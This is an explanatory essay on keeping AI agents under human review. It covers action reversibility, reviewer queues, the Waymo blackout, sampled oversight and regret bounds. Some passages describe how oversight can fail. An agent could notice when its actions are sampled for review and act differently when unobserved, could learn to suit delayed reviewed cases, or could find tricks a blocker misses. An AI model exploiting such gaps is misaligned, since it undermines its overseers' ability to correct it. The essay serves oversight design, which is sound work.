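The third term in Cohn and colleagues' formula is the average, over the possible answers, of the best result the agent can still reach given each answer. An action that rules out an option lowers this average only if some likely answer would have made that option the best one. The agent could therefore do job A during the wait, even though it was irreversible. Doing job B would have lowered the average, because half the possible answers would have shown that the agent had done it wrong.

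Now suppose that the agent can overwrite its work on B in one step. It does A, makes a guess at B, waits one more step for the answer, and corrects B if necessary. Three steps cost 0.6, and half the time it needs a fourth, so the expected total is

0.9 + 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2

This is higher than the 1.1 from leaving B alone. If the agent first needs a separate step to undo its wrong guess, the total falls to 1.1, and if undoing takes longer, the agent should leave B alone. A reversible guess is worth making only if the agent can undo it quickly enough and nobody relies on it in the meantime.

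Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply similar reasoning to language-model agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. A late answer from a reviewer has much the same effect. The paper sorts actions into four classes. Some only read information. Some, such as creating a file, can be exactly reversed. Others, such as booking a ticket with a cancellation fee, can be compensated for but not fully undone. The rest, such as settling a payment, are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", because planning skill cannot take back a payment that has gone through. Better tools can help, such as a booking system with free cancellation, and so can moving the irreversible steps to the end.

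When new instructions arrive, one method finds the earliest action that conflicts with them and cannot be exactly undone. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for the rest, and replans from there. If an agent has arranged a trip in 12 steps and the user objects to the hotel it booked at step 8, the method keeps the first seven steps. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. However, the tools were simulated, and nobody else was changing the same calendar or files.

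It is less clear how many reversible actions agents have. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Effect of the tool | Share of tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 62.1% | Act |
| The agent can restore the earlier state | 5.8% | Act, then tell someone |
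| The agent can compensate at a known, limited cost | 3.4% | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | 21.5% | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 49 fall into the two classes where the agent can undo or repair the effects on its own. The true number may be lower, because the researchers drafted these labels with AI assistance, and a later review was mostly more cautious. When one of the researchers rated 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, 67 ratings were more cautious than the draft and six were less so. The table counts tools rather than how often agents use them, but it suggests that much of an agent's useful work during a wait will consist of reading, searching and preparing drafts.

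### Undoing also assumes a pause

Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The last condition becomes harder to meet the longer the agent waits. For example, an email draft that was private at noon may have readers by 12:30.

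Changes by other people cause a similar problem. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another person then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. This erased the other person's work in every case. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's change preserved that work. When both edits were on the same line, this second method left the file unchanged, so the agent's edit remained.

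The results for databases and code were similar. An agent created a table in a database, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. In a code project, a standard undo command removed a contributor's later change from the current version of the project's history and left the agent's change in place.

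These were small tests on files that the researchers created for the purpose, so they don't measure how often such losses happen, but they do show that simple undo methods rely on the pause assumption. An action that is reversible when the agent takes it may be irreversible by the time the answer arrives. An agent that expects a long wait should therefore work where others won't build on its guesses, such as in a private copy, or clearly mark its changes as provisional.

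Restoring the agent's own memory is easier but solves less. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that can return an agent's long-term memory to any earlier version, but it explicitly leaves out effects on outside services. If only the memory is restored, the agent may forget that it already sent an email and send it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can use what it learned.

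Preparation can make recovery more reliable. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that works out a compensating action for each step while planning a task. If the task fails, SagaLLM runs these actions in reverse order. An agent could do the same before waiting for a reviewer, so that it knows how to withdraw each provisional step if the reviewer says no.

### Keeping options open

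Inaction can also be irreversible. If an agent asks whether to accept an offer that expires at five o'clock and the answer comes at six, it is too late to accept. Making a refundable booking before five may cost a small fee, but it preserves more choices than doing nothing because the reviewer can still say yes or no.

The server hall has a similar trade-off. The reviewer can choose anything from gentle to full cooling when the hall is at 24 °C, but only strong cooling makes sense at 30 °C. If the controller cools the hall more than necessary during the review, it wastes some electricity but keeps nearly all of those choices open. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the reviewer is to choose an option that would otherwise disappear.

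However, an agent should limit what it does to keep options open. Booking every hotel in a city would preserve its user's choices but take options away from everyone else. Acquiring more money, access or computing power also keeps many options open, which is one reason to restrict an agent to a short list of permitted interim actions instead of telling it to maximise its future choices.

### Does a safe fallback always exist?

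An interim policy also needs a *fallback*, something the agent can safely do for as long as the wait lasts. A definition that works backwards from the end of the wait makes this testable:

- Every harmless state has a fallback for zero steps.
- A state has a fallback for m steps if some action leads only to harmless states that each have a fallback for m − 1 steps.

An agent has a fallback for an unlimited wait if it can always stay within some set of harmless states. The server hall has such a set while its equipment works. The controller can turn full cooling on at 27 °C and off at 20 °C, and repeat this for as long as necessary.

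But such a fallback does not always exist. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can't safely wait even one step, because one of its two actions leads to disaster and it doesn't know which. In Kosoy's dangerous states, a catastrophe can strike whatever the agent does, so every additional step carries some risk. Most real fallbacks are imperfect too, since a fan can fail. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the risk is 0.6% over an hour but 63% over a week. Whether a fallback is safe enough can therefore depend on how long the reviewer takes to answer.

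Sometimes a fallback exists but runs out. Suppose a fault weakens the cooling plant, so that the hall warms by 0.1 °C a minute even at full cooling. At 24 °C, full cooling is a safe fallback for 60 minutes. At 27 °C, it lasts exactly 30. The controller therefore has to ask by the time the hall reaches

30 °C − 0.1 × (longest possible wait in minutes)

For a 30-minute review, the controller can rely on cooling alone if it notices the fault before the temperature passes 27 °C. If the answer might take two hours, that limit drops to 18 °C, so a controller that first notices the fault at 24 °C needs a stronger fallback, such as shutting down some of the servers. This protects the equipment but interrupts the people who use it. Someone has to decide before the fault occurs whether the controller may shut down servers without asking.

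## Reviewer capacity, sampled review and predicted answers

The server-hall examples so far have mostly used a fixed review time of 30 minutes. In practice, the delay depends on how many other requests the reviewer has to answer. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to read a case can still take hours to return it, and the longest delays are likely when many agents run into trouble at once.

### How a queue turns minutes into hours

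Suppose one reviewer serves several server halls and handles six cases an hour. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average review delay as

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The table assumes that each hall sends one request every two hours.

| Halls | Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average review delay |
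|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 11 | 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 12 | 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 halls to 11 adds 38% more work but makes the average delay four times as long. The chance that an answer takes longer than t hours is e^(−(μ−λ)t), so with eight halls, 37% of answers take longer than the 30-minute average and 14% take more than an hour. A hall that overheats in 30 minutes, as in the earlier examples, would reach its limit before the answer arrived in more than a third of cases.

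The model makes several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate.
- Reading times vary widely around ten minutes, with many short cases and a few very long ones.
- A single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, never stops and never slows down.
- Nobody withdraws a request.
- The queue has had time to settle.

Some of these assumptions make the delay seem longer than it needs to be. If every case took exactly ten minutes, the average delay with ten halls would fall from 60 minutes to 35. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would instead cut it to about 12 minutes, because both reviewers would be busy at once only a quarter of the time.

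It is too optimistic to assume that requests are independent, since a heat wave warms every hall on the same afternoon. Suppose 25 requests arrive in one hour, with nobody waiting beforehand. The reviewer handles six and leaves 19. If arrivals then return to five an hour, the queue shrinks by one request an hour and takes 19 hours to clear. With two reviewers, 13 requests would be left after the first hour, and the queue would clear in less than two more hours.

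The order in which a reviewer answers requests also matters. If an approval is useful for only 30 minutes, a new request with three others ahead of it will be answered too late. The queue takes about 16 hours to fall from 19 requests to three, and a reviewer who works through it in order will spend those hours returning nearly every answer too late. It would be better to drop the expired requests and start with the newest, as long as each controller has a safe fallback for when no answer comes.

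### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go, then wait for the answer. Answers usually come promptly, and these waits caused no notable problems in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

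The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Not all of them happened at dark signals, and some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage, the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this blackout, hundreds of cars sent many requests at once about the same event.

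SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the taxis hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes as a result. The surge also delayed emergency workers who called Waymo's hotline to get the stopped cars moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

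Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

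The right moment to stop is easier to see afterwards, but the arithmetic of queues supports Koopman's point about acting early. In the server-hall example, every extra hour with 25 requests adds 19 cases to the queue, which means another 19 hours of work at the normal rate.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays compound beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a jam may achieve nothing until the car in front moves. Smith also considers a car more autonomous if, while it waits for an answer, it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place than if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

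Aurora (2026), a company that operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that if no one answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A car in the middle of a gridlocked junction has fewer places to go, so it would have to choose where to stop before sending a request.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about broken traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. This seems the more important change, because one decision by a person can replace many identical ones. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

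Rules that California adopted in April require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also set standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff. The announcement lists no time limit for answering requests from the cars.

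In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The cars could not get through flooded streets, so faster answers might not have helped much.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such companies have enough reviewers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But how long a car waits for help also depends on how often the cars request it and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

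Waymo disclosed, in a letter published with Aurora's, that an answer takes seconds on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Most of the time, the people answering are in much the same position as a reviewer whose agents withdraw their questions. Staffing based on normal days may be far too low if an unusual event stops the cars from resolving their own requests.

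### Deciding which robot to help first

A fleet with few supervisors needs a rule for sharing them out. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied N robots that share M people, where N is much larger than M. The robots all use the same policy and learn from the help that any of them receives. The researchers measure a rule by its return on human effort:

ROHE = E[(M/N) · (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total human time)]

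The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. At every step, software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free person to the robot with the highest score. People stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

The researchers' own rule puts robots that are stuck first, then robots that are unsure what to do, and then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because untrained robots get stuck often and putting a fallen one back on its feet teaches the fleet nothing. This leaves people more time to steer robots through difficult stretches, which gives the whole fleet examples to learn from. In simulations with 100 robots, on tasks that included walking on two or four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand, the rule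 achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives.

The size of that gain shows how much a good order of work can matter, but the experimental setting made a large gain easier to achieve. Each robot had its own copy of the environment, so a fallen robot never blocked another. In San Francisco, leaving a stuck car idle so that people could collect more useful training data would have made traffic worse. ROHE also adds up human time across the fleet without limiting how long any one robot waits, so a rule can score well even if it leaves a few robots waiting a very long time.

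### Acting on a predicted answer

Christiano has proposed a way for a system to need far fewer human answers. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it sends the case to a person with a small probability, perhaps 1 in 100,000. Whether or not it sends the case, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. When a person does review a case, their answer may come long after the decision, and it helps to train the predictor. Christiano calls this having a human "in the counterfactual loop", because the system relies on the judgement that a person *would* have given.

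This is a form of sampled review, in which people judge a small random share of actions and the agent learns from those judgements how to act in all cases. Ten server halls, each making one decision a minute, make 14,400 decisions a day. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all of them would keep 100 people busy around the clock. A random 0.5% is 72 cases a day, or three an hour. A single reviewer on duty could return each answer in 20 minutes on average, including the wait before the review starts. The halls don't wait for those answers, so a longer delay would slow down learning but not the cooling.

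Random sampling also prevents surges in the reviewer's workload. A heat wave that made the controllers unsure would normally lead them to send more questions, but a 0.5% sample of the same number of decisions still produces three cases an hour. The drawback is that the reviewer would see only about 12 cases from a four-hour heat wave. The controllers therefore still need a way to request help, and the designers should keep those requests separate from the sample because the cases an agent chooses to send are not random.

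Reviewers who see only 1% of decisions can also spend 100 times as long on each one for the same total effort. Christiano's online-learning proposal on Arbital depends on this extra time, since it has the reviewer consult other AI systems that look for faults in an answer. Someone reviewing a cooling decision could take an afternoon to check the maintenance records and ask a colleague. The predictor then learns to predict a careful judgement, which may be better than the one the same person would give under pressure.

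The system avoids what it predicts people would reject, so it depends on those predictions being right. They are most likely to be wrong in situations unlike any that people have judged before. The Blocker in Human Intervention RL failed in this way when its agent discovered a new trick. Sampled review throughout the agent's use would eventually catch such a trick.

A blackout is harder, because it may be over before any sampled answers arrive. If each of the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco had called for a confirmation, a 1% sample would have sent people about 70 requests, which they could surely have handled. But the cars would have made the other 6,930 crossings on predictions about unusual conditions. A wrong prediction could have caused a collision, which is worse than a traffic jam.

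### Why a small sample can be enough

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the method as a strict version of something developers already do. They often keep collecting data after deployment and label a fraction of it. Sampled review chooses that fraction at random and uses it for continuous training. In return, it offers a guarantee, which rests on three premises:

- **An unpredictable draw.** The agent makes its decision before the draw and cannot tell how it will come out.
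- **Matching cases.** Apart from the review itself, the cases that people review are like the rest. The agent has the same information and options, and its actions have the same effects.
- **Successful learning.** The agent learns to do well on the cases that people review.

If the selection of cases for review is unpredictable and the reviewed cases are similar to the unreviewed ones, the agent must do about as well on both, on average. If it does well on the reviewed cases, it therefore does well overall.

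To put this in symbols, let x_t be the score that a reviewer would give decision t, and let d_t be 1 if the draw selects that decision and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of selection and the draw is independent of the score, then

E[Σ d_t · x_t] = p · E[Σ x_t]

The total score in the sample is, on average, a share p of the total over all decisions. If reviewers look at 0.5% of decisions and find three bad ones, the best estimate is about 600 in all. Training on the sample works for the same reason: anything that improves the expected score of the sampled decisions improves the expected score of all decisions by the same proportion.

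The draw can become predictable by accident. If the reviewer works from nine to five and the system samples only during those hours, the controller's behaviour at night never affects its score. The same problem would arise if reviewed requests went through a different server that the agent could detect. The system can avoid the first problem by sampling at night too and letting those cases wait until morning, which is possible only because the agent doesn't need the answer. Christiano doubts that developers will often need cryptographically secure random numbers. That seems right for a cooling controller, but developers may need to take more care with an agent that can inspect the software it runs on.

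A clean sample is also weak evidence that rare errors are absent. If 1% of decisions are bad, there is about a 5% chance that 300 randomly chosen cases contain none, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The guarantee concerns averages, so it offers little protection where a single decision can do great harm.

### When the reviewed action arrives late

Reviewed and unreviewed cases stop matching if a reviewed action has to wait for its verdict. Suppose the controller is choosing between moderate and strong cooling at 24 °C, with the hall warming by 0.2 °C a minute. If the draw doesn't select the decision for review, the new setting starts immediately. If it does, the old setting stays in place for the 30-minute review, and the new one starts at 30 °C. Each setting's score reflects what it achieves once it is running.

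| Setting | Score if it starts at 24 °C | Score if it starts at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate cooling | 5 | −5 |
| Strong cooling | 3 | 6 |

Only reviewed decisions receive a score, and all of those start late. Training therefore favours strong cooling, which scores 6 where moderate cooling scores −5. But if people review 1% of decisions, strong cooling averages only 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 6 = 3.03 across all decisions, while moderate cooling averages 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 5 = 4.90. The controller therefore scores well in review while wasting electricity in the other 99% of cases.

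The agent has learned to act well when its actions arrive 30 minutes late, because only those delayed actions count towards its training. This happens even though the draw is unpredictable, the reviewer scores the results correctly, and the agent does not try to deceive anyone.

The reviewer could instead score each setting as if it had started at 24 °C. This would teach the controller to choose moderate cooling, as it should. But the reviewed halls would still get moderate cooling at 30 °C, and a reviewer who sees a hall overheating may find it hard to give the setting a good score.

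If the world waits during the review, as in an untimed game of chess, the problem disappears.

### Three ways to handle a reviewed action

Christiano's proposals treat the selected action in three ways. The online-learning design on Arbital normally holds back the answer until the review is finished. This can stop a bad action before it does harm, but only in the small share of cases drawn for review. In a live environment, that benefit is modest given that holding back the answer can distort what the agent learns.

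With a human in the counterfactual loop, the system acts at once and a person scores the decision later, so review doesn't change when an action starts or what effects it has. The reviewer should see the information the agent had when it acted, so that they don't mark the agent down for a fan that failed afterwards. This method is a good choice for most cooling decisions, but it doesn't prevent the reviewed action from doing harm.

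Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a third design, which discards the reviewed action. It uses two learners, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system carries it out without further checks.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system carries it out and B receives a score of 0.
3. If B does challenge it, a person gives A a score of 1 or −1 for the proposal and B a score of 1 or −1 for the challenge. The person can consult further AI assistants built in the same way.
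4. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

B gains from a challenge whenever the person is more than 50% likely to agree with it. Of the 14,400 daily decisions in the server halls, about 144 would reach B. If B challenged one in ten of those, a person would see only about 14 a day, which saves a lot of human time.

Discarding the proposal avoids late action, because the new setting suits the hall as it is after the review. It also prevents the agent from influencing its score through the action's effects, because the action is never taken. But the hall keeps warming during the review and needs an interim policy. The person has to judge the discarded setting from its description and never finds out whether it would have worked.

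The challenges also make the sample non-random, because A receives scores only for proposals that B chose to challenge. If B consistently overlooks one kind of mistake, A never receives a bad score for it. Nobody can estimate the total number of faults by scaling up the number found, as they could with a random sample. A simple fix would be to send a person a few of the unchallenged proposals as well.

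| Treatment of the reviewed action | Does it match the unreviewed cases? | Main weakness in a live environment |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the verdict | Only if the world waits too | The action starts late, and the agent may learn to plan for that |
| Act now, score later | Yes | A harmful action has already taken effect |
| Discard it and choose again | The proposal does, but the wait does not | The agent needs an interim policy, and nobody sees the proposal's results |

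The agent could also draw two proposals independently from the same policy, carry out one immediately and send the other to the reviewer. No action would have to wait for review, and the reviewed proposal would have no effects that could influence its score. As with discarding, the reviewer would have to predict the results instead of observing them.

### How good the answers are

A predictor trained on careless judgements learns to repeat their mistakes, and queues give reviewers a strong reason to hurry. In the example with 11 halls, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case returns answers after two hours on average. At eight minutes per case the average delay falls to 30 minutes, and at five it falls to about nine. A reviewer who skims a little sees the backlog shrink at once, but the mistakes they miss may not be found for weeks.

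Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that supervising automated systems weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents often trust the agent's plan to describe what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

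Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment of its own, so it gives no figure for how quickly accuracy falls as the workload grows. It recommends, among other measures, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping them in practice at the underlying task.

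Sampled review could help with some of this, because reviewers can consider a few cases carefully instead of hastily approving a stream of them. It can also keep reviewers in practice if one person samples from many machines. The software could ask reviewers what they would do before showing them what the agent did, so that the agent's choice doesn't influence their answers. But any remaining errors have a wider effect than in ordinary review, because a wrong score in the sample can affect thousands of predicted answers, while a wrong approval affects only one request.

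An agent can miss a reviewer's mistakes, though designers sometimes assume it will catch them. All seven companies in the study by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. Tesla checks its remote staff more directly, through sampled review. Its letter, published with Aurora's, describes random audits of past help requests and extra coaching for workers who lack the necessary knowledge.

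Review can go badly even without time pressure. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues could choose when to do their weekly reviews and found the workload manageable. But they described the task as "tiring", "boring" and "tedious", and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. They also had no shared idea of what the assistant should do. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. A predictor trained on such feedback would have no consistent standard to learn.

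The researchers did not count how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study is evidence more about the work than about its accuracy. It also shows that some improvements to the work conflict with sampling. In week 9, the tutors received a filter that let them pick conversations by features such as length, and seven of the eight valued the control. But if they use it to avoid long chats, the assistant gets no feedback on long chats. A compromise would be to draw each tutor's conversations at random and let the tutor decide the order in which to read them. Tutors could also choose a few extra chats, which the software would keep out of the sample.

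## How much harm can be done before a review takes effect

When people review an agent's decisions afterwards, the agent can repeat a mistake until the correction takes effect. Whether people can accept that depends on how much harm the agent can do in the meantime. One line of AI safety research tries to bound that harm.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed that researchers first solve alignment for "low-stakes" decisions. An aligned system is, roughly, one that does what people want as well as it can. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

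This is the main safety argument that lets the world move during a review. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but training on the new cases corrects it before the damage adds up. The argument uses three quantities:

- **T** is the total number of decisions.
- **ρ** is the most that any single decision can lose, including its later effects, if all later decisions are aligned.
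- **k** is the latency. Training on everything up to decision t must be finished in time for decision t + k.

The latency, k, is the correction delay counted in decisions. If reviews in the server hall take 30 minutes but the controller is updated only once a day, k can reach 1,470.

Christiano wants the system's total value to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. The average shortfall per decision would then be at most a constant multiple of ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the system makes more decisions.

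### How the argument works

The first step splits the total shortfall into one loss per decision. Suppose a short run has three decisions and an aligned controller takes over at different points.

| Decisions by the actual controller | Decisions by an aligned controller | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 30 |
| The first | The last two | 28 |
| The first two | The last | 27 |
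| All three | None | 21 |

Each row differs from the one above by a single decision. The three decisions lose 2, 1 and 6 units, which add up to the total shortfall of 9. In general,

shortfall = Σ [U_t(aligned choice) − U_t(actual choice)]

where U_t(y) is the expected value of choosing y at step t if every later decision is aligned.

This definition includes each decision's long-term effects when calculating regret. Under Christiano's earlier definition on Arbital, the controller that switched off the cooling at the end of a shift had no regret. This one counts the next shift's loss of 10 units as soon as the controller turns the cooling off.

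The next step treats the sum as the regret of a learning algorithm. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes the policy slightly after each judgement. If the step size η is small, the policy takes a long time to become good, which adds a loss of roughly 1/η. If η is large, the policy overreacts to single cases, which adds roughly ηT. Choosing η = 1/√T makes both losses roughly √T, and multiplying by ρ gives the regret in units of value. Christiano works through the case k = 1, where each correction arrives before the next decision, and expects longer delays to work in much the same way.

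The √T result compares the learner with one fixed policy, and it has been proved only for *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads towards the best policy. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano argues that this matters less than it seems, because anything that stops training from finding the best policy should hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike. To consider an alignment method satisfactory, we would also have to show that an aligned policy is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. These are reasons to expect a similar result for neural networks, but they don't prove one.

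The argument also needs a good objective, since training requires the value of U_t. Nobody can calculate U_t exactly, and the evidence about some decisions takes years to appear. Christiano therefore settles for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people can judge now. He thinks finding a good objective is the main difficulty that remains once the stakes are low.

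### One controller and a hundred

Suppose that a bad cooling decision can lose at most 10 units, that corrections take 30 decisions, and that the controller makes 10,000 decisions, about a week's worth. Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound is

10 × 30 × √10,000 = 30,000 units

or 3 units a decision. No decision can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative, if not very reassuring.

If a hundred copies of the controller run in a hundred halls, they make 3,000 decisions in 30 minutes and a million in a week. The bound becomes 10 × 3,000 × 1,000 = 30 million units, or 30 a decision. This bound is useless because a controller that always made the worst possible choice would lose only 10 a decision. The bound falls below 10 a decision after 900 decisions (15 hours) for a single controller, but only after nine million decisions (about two months) for a hundred copies.

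Copies make more mistakes before the first correction, but they also produce a hundred times as many lessons, so they probably don't make learning much harder.

Older results on delayed feedback support this intuition. In *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002), Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that the best worst-case strategy, with finitely many actions and outcomes, is to split the decisions among several learners. With k = 30, the first learner takes decisions 1, 31, 61 and so on, so it always has its last answer before it acts again. Each learner makes about 333 decisions and has a regret of about 10 × √333 ≈ 183 units. All 30 together have a regret of about 5,500 units, or 0.55 a decision. In symbols,

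k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

With a hundred controllers, k and T both grow a hundredfold, and the bound is still 0.55 a decision.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) explain in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* why nobody can do better in the worst case. If conditions stayed the same for 30 decisions and then changed unpredictably, each block of 30 would amount to a single decision with 30 times as much at stake.

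For convex losses, ordinary gradient descent achieves the same rate without splitting into separate learners. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), whose bound is of order √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. So Christiano's bound appears correct but looser than necessary under his own assumptions, and the alarming result for a hundred copies comes from that looseness.

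Because the bound uses total delay, a few slow reviews also have little effect on the average. If 99% of reviews take 10 decisions and 1% take 1,000, the average delay is about 20 decisions, and the bound is about 0.46 units per decision. If every review took 1,000 decisions, the bound would be about 3.2. The average is less reassuring if the slow 1% are the cases with the most at stake.

Joulani and colleagues found that delay matters even less when outcomes under the same setting differ only by chance. Suppose one cooling setting is always 10 units better than another on average, with independent random variation each minute. A learner may try the worse setting up to 30 times before it receives the result of the first attempt. That adds at most about 300 units to its total regret, however long it runs. Spread over the week, this is 0.03 units per decision.

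### When the best decision changes

These results compare the learner with one fixed rule. In a changing world, even the best fixed rule may be poor. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, compare the learner with a sequence of decisions that can change over time. Their bound is of order

√(kT(P + 1))

where k is the longest delay and P is the total distance that the best decision moves. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case.

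Suppose the best setting swings from one end of its range to the other twice a day, or 14 times a week, as the weather warms and cools. If the full range counts as a distance of 1, the bound rises from 0.55 to about 2.1 units a decision. If the best setting swung across its range every 30 minutes, it would change before the controller had learned it, and the bound would reach 10, which is too high to rule anything out.

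A controller can avoid some of this by observing the weather and learning one rule that covers both day and night. The problem is worst when conditions change in ways the controller can't observe.

Wan and colleagues could base their guarantee on the average delay instead of the longest one only under extra conditions, such as answers arriving in the same order as the decisions. Qiu and colleagues removed the ordering condition, so reviewers can take urgent cases first without losing this guarantee.

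| Approach | One controller, units a decision | A hundred controllers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's bound | 3 | 30 | Low stakes, a good objective, and training that works about as well as it does on convex losses |
| Standard bound with delay | 0.55 | 0.55 | One fixed rule to compare with, and a judgement on every decision |
| Extra loss from delay when only luck varies | 0.03 | 0.03 | Two settings whose average quality never changes |
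| Bound with 14 swings in the best decision | 2.1 | 2.1 | Convex losses, and all halls needing the same change at the same time |

The figures for a hundred controllers assume that every copy learns from every other copy's reviews and that somebody judges all one million decisions. If people reviewed only a sample, the copies would have far fewer reviews to learn from.

### When effects outlast the decision

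Most of these bounds assume that each decision's loss doesn't depend on earlier decisions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how badly this can go wrong with an example in which one particular first action causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does next. The player's ordinary regret is zero because no later choice would have helped, even though a player who started differently would have lost nothing.

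Arora and colleagues define *policy regret*, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the learner had followed another strategy from the start. They prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret when early actions can have permanent effects.

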